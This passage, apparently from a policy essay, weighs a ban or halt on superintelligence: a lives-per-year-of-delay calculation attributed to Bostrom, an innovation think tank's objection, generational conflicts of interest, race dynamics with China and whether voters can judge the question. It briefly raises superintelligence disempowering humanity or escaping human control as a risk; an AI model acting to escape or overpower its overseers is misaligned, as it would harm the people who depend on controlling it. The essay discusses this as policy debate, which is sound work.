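A later vote can lift a ban on superintelligence, but it cannot bring back people who died while the ban was in force. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence makes this the main reason not to wait long. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would cost

170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million lives

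which is about 0.8% of the people alive. If only they count, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to reduce it by about 15.5 points. On these assumptions, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose could cost more lives than it saved even if it eliminated a 10% risk of extinction, a figure that they say many experts accept.

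A 20-year halt that removed a 10% risk of extinction would save lives overall if superintelligence would have prevented fewer than about two thirds of the deaths in those years. Doctors could still use existing AI during a halt, so that share should include only deaths that less capable systems could not prevent. Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that supports faster innovation, made a less extreme argument against the American bill. It called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower the cost of living (ITIF, 2026). This objection is strongest against the ban on precursor characteristics, which could remove tools that researchers already use, and weaker against a ban limited to systems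 that could disempower humanity.

People's interests in the timing also differ. An 80-year-old woman with a fatal illness has little to lose if superintelligence is built now, and she might gain centuries of life. Her ten-year-old grandson could lose almost his whole life, and he might gain just as much if it were built 20 years later. They could rationally vote on opposite sides. Her claim to possible treatment is a serious reason to keep a halt short, but it does not entitle her to risk his life.

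### Whether rivals would stop

A halt that binds only careful developers may leave the decision to reckless ones. If China builds superintelligence during an American pause, Americans will have given up their influence over it but still face the danger. Scher and colleagues accept this argument, so they want a treaty with inspections instead of a national ban.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that racing has three dangers of its own: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the superintelligence that the winner builds. Either side might attack first if it feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush could provoke it into racing too.

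Winning the race to build superintelligence helps only if the winner can control it. If nobody can, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one and would arrive sooner. If people can control it, who owns it matters a great deal, because a dictator who had it could be impossible to remove. The argument for racing is therefore strongest for someone who is confident about control and distrusts the rival government. Even then, it supports building superintelligence as the lesser evil, and does not show that anyone outside the winning country agreed to the risk.

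### Whether the public knows enough to choose

Most voters have never studied AI, and the words they would vote on are becoming less clear. In September Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. If the new name catches on, voters may not know whether a proposal to ban superintelligence covers a machine that could overthrow governments or the chatbot on their phones.

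Voters' ignorance is a good objection to an immediate referendum. It is a weaker argument for leaving the choice to companies, which know more about their models but also profit from them. Experts disagree widely about the danger, so voters cannot simply adopt their answer. Part of the question, such as how much risk to accept for a longer life, is not technical, and engineers have no special authority over it once people have heard the range of estimates.

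People can also learn, as the lay members of the Cambridge board did during the city's seven-month review. A worldwide inquiry would be harder to organise. But even if superintelligence would prevent nearly every death, a seven-month delay would be worth the lives lost in that time if it reduced the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point.
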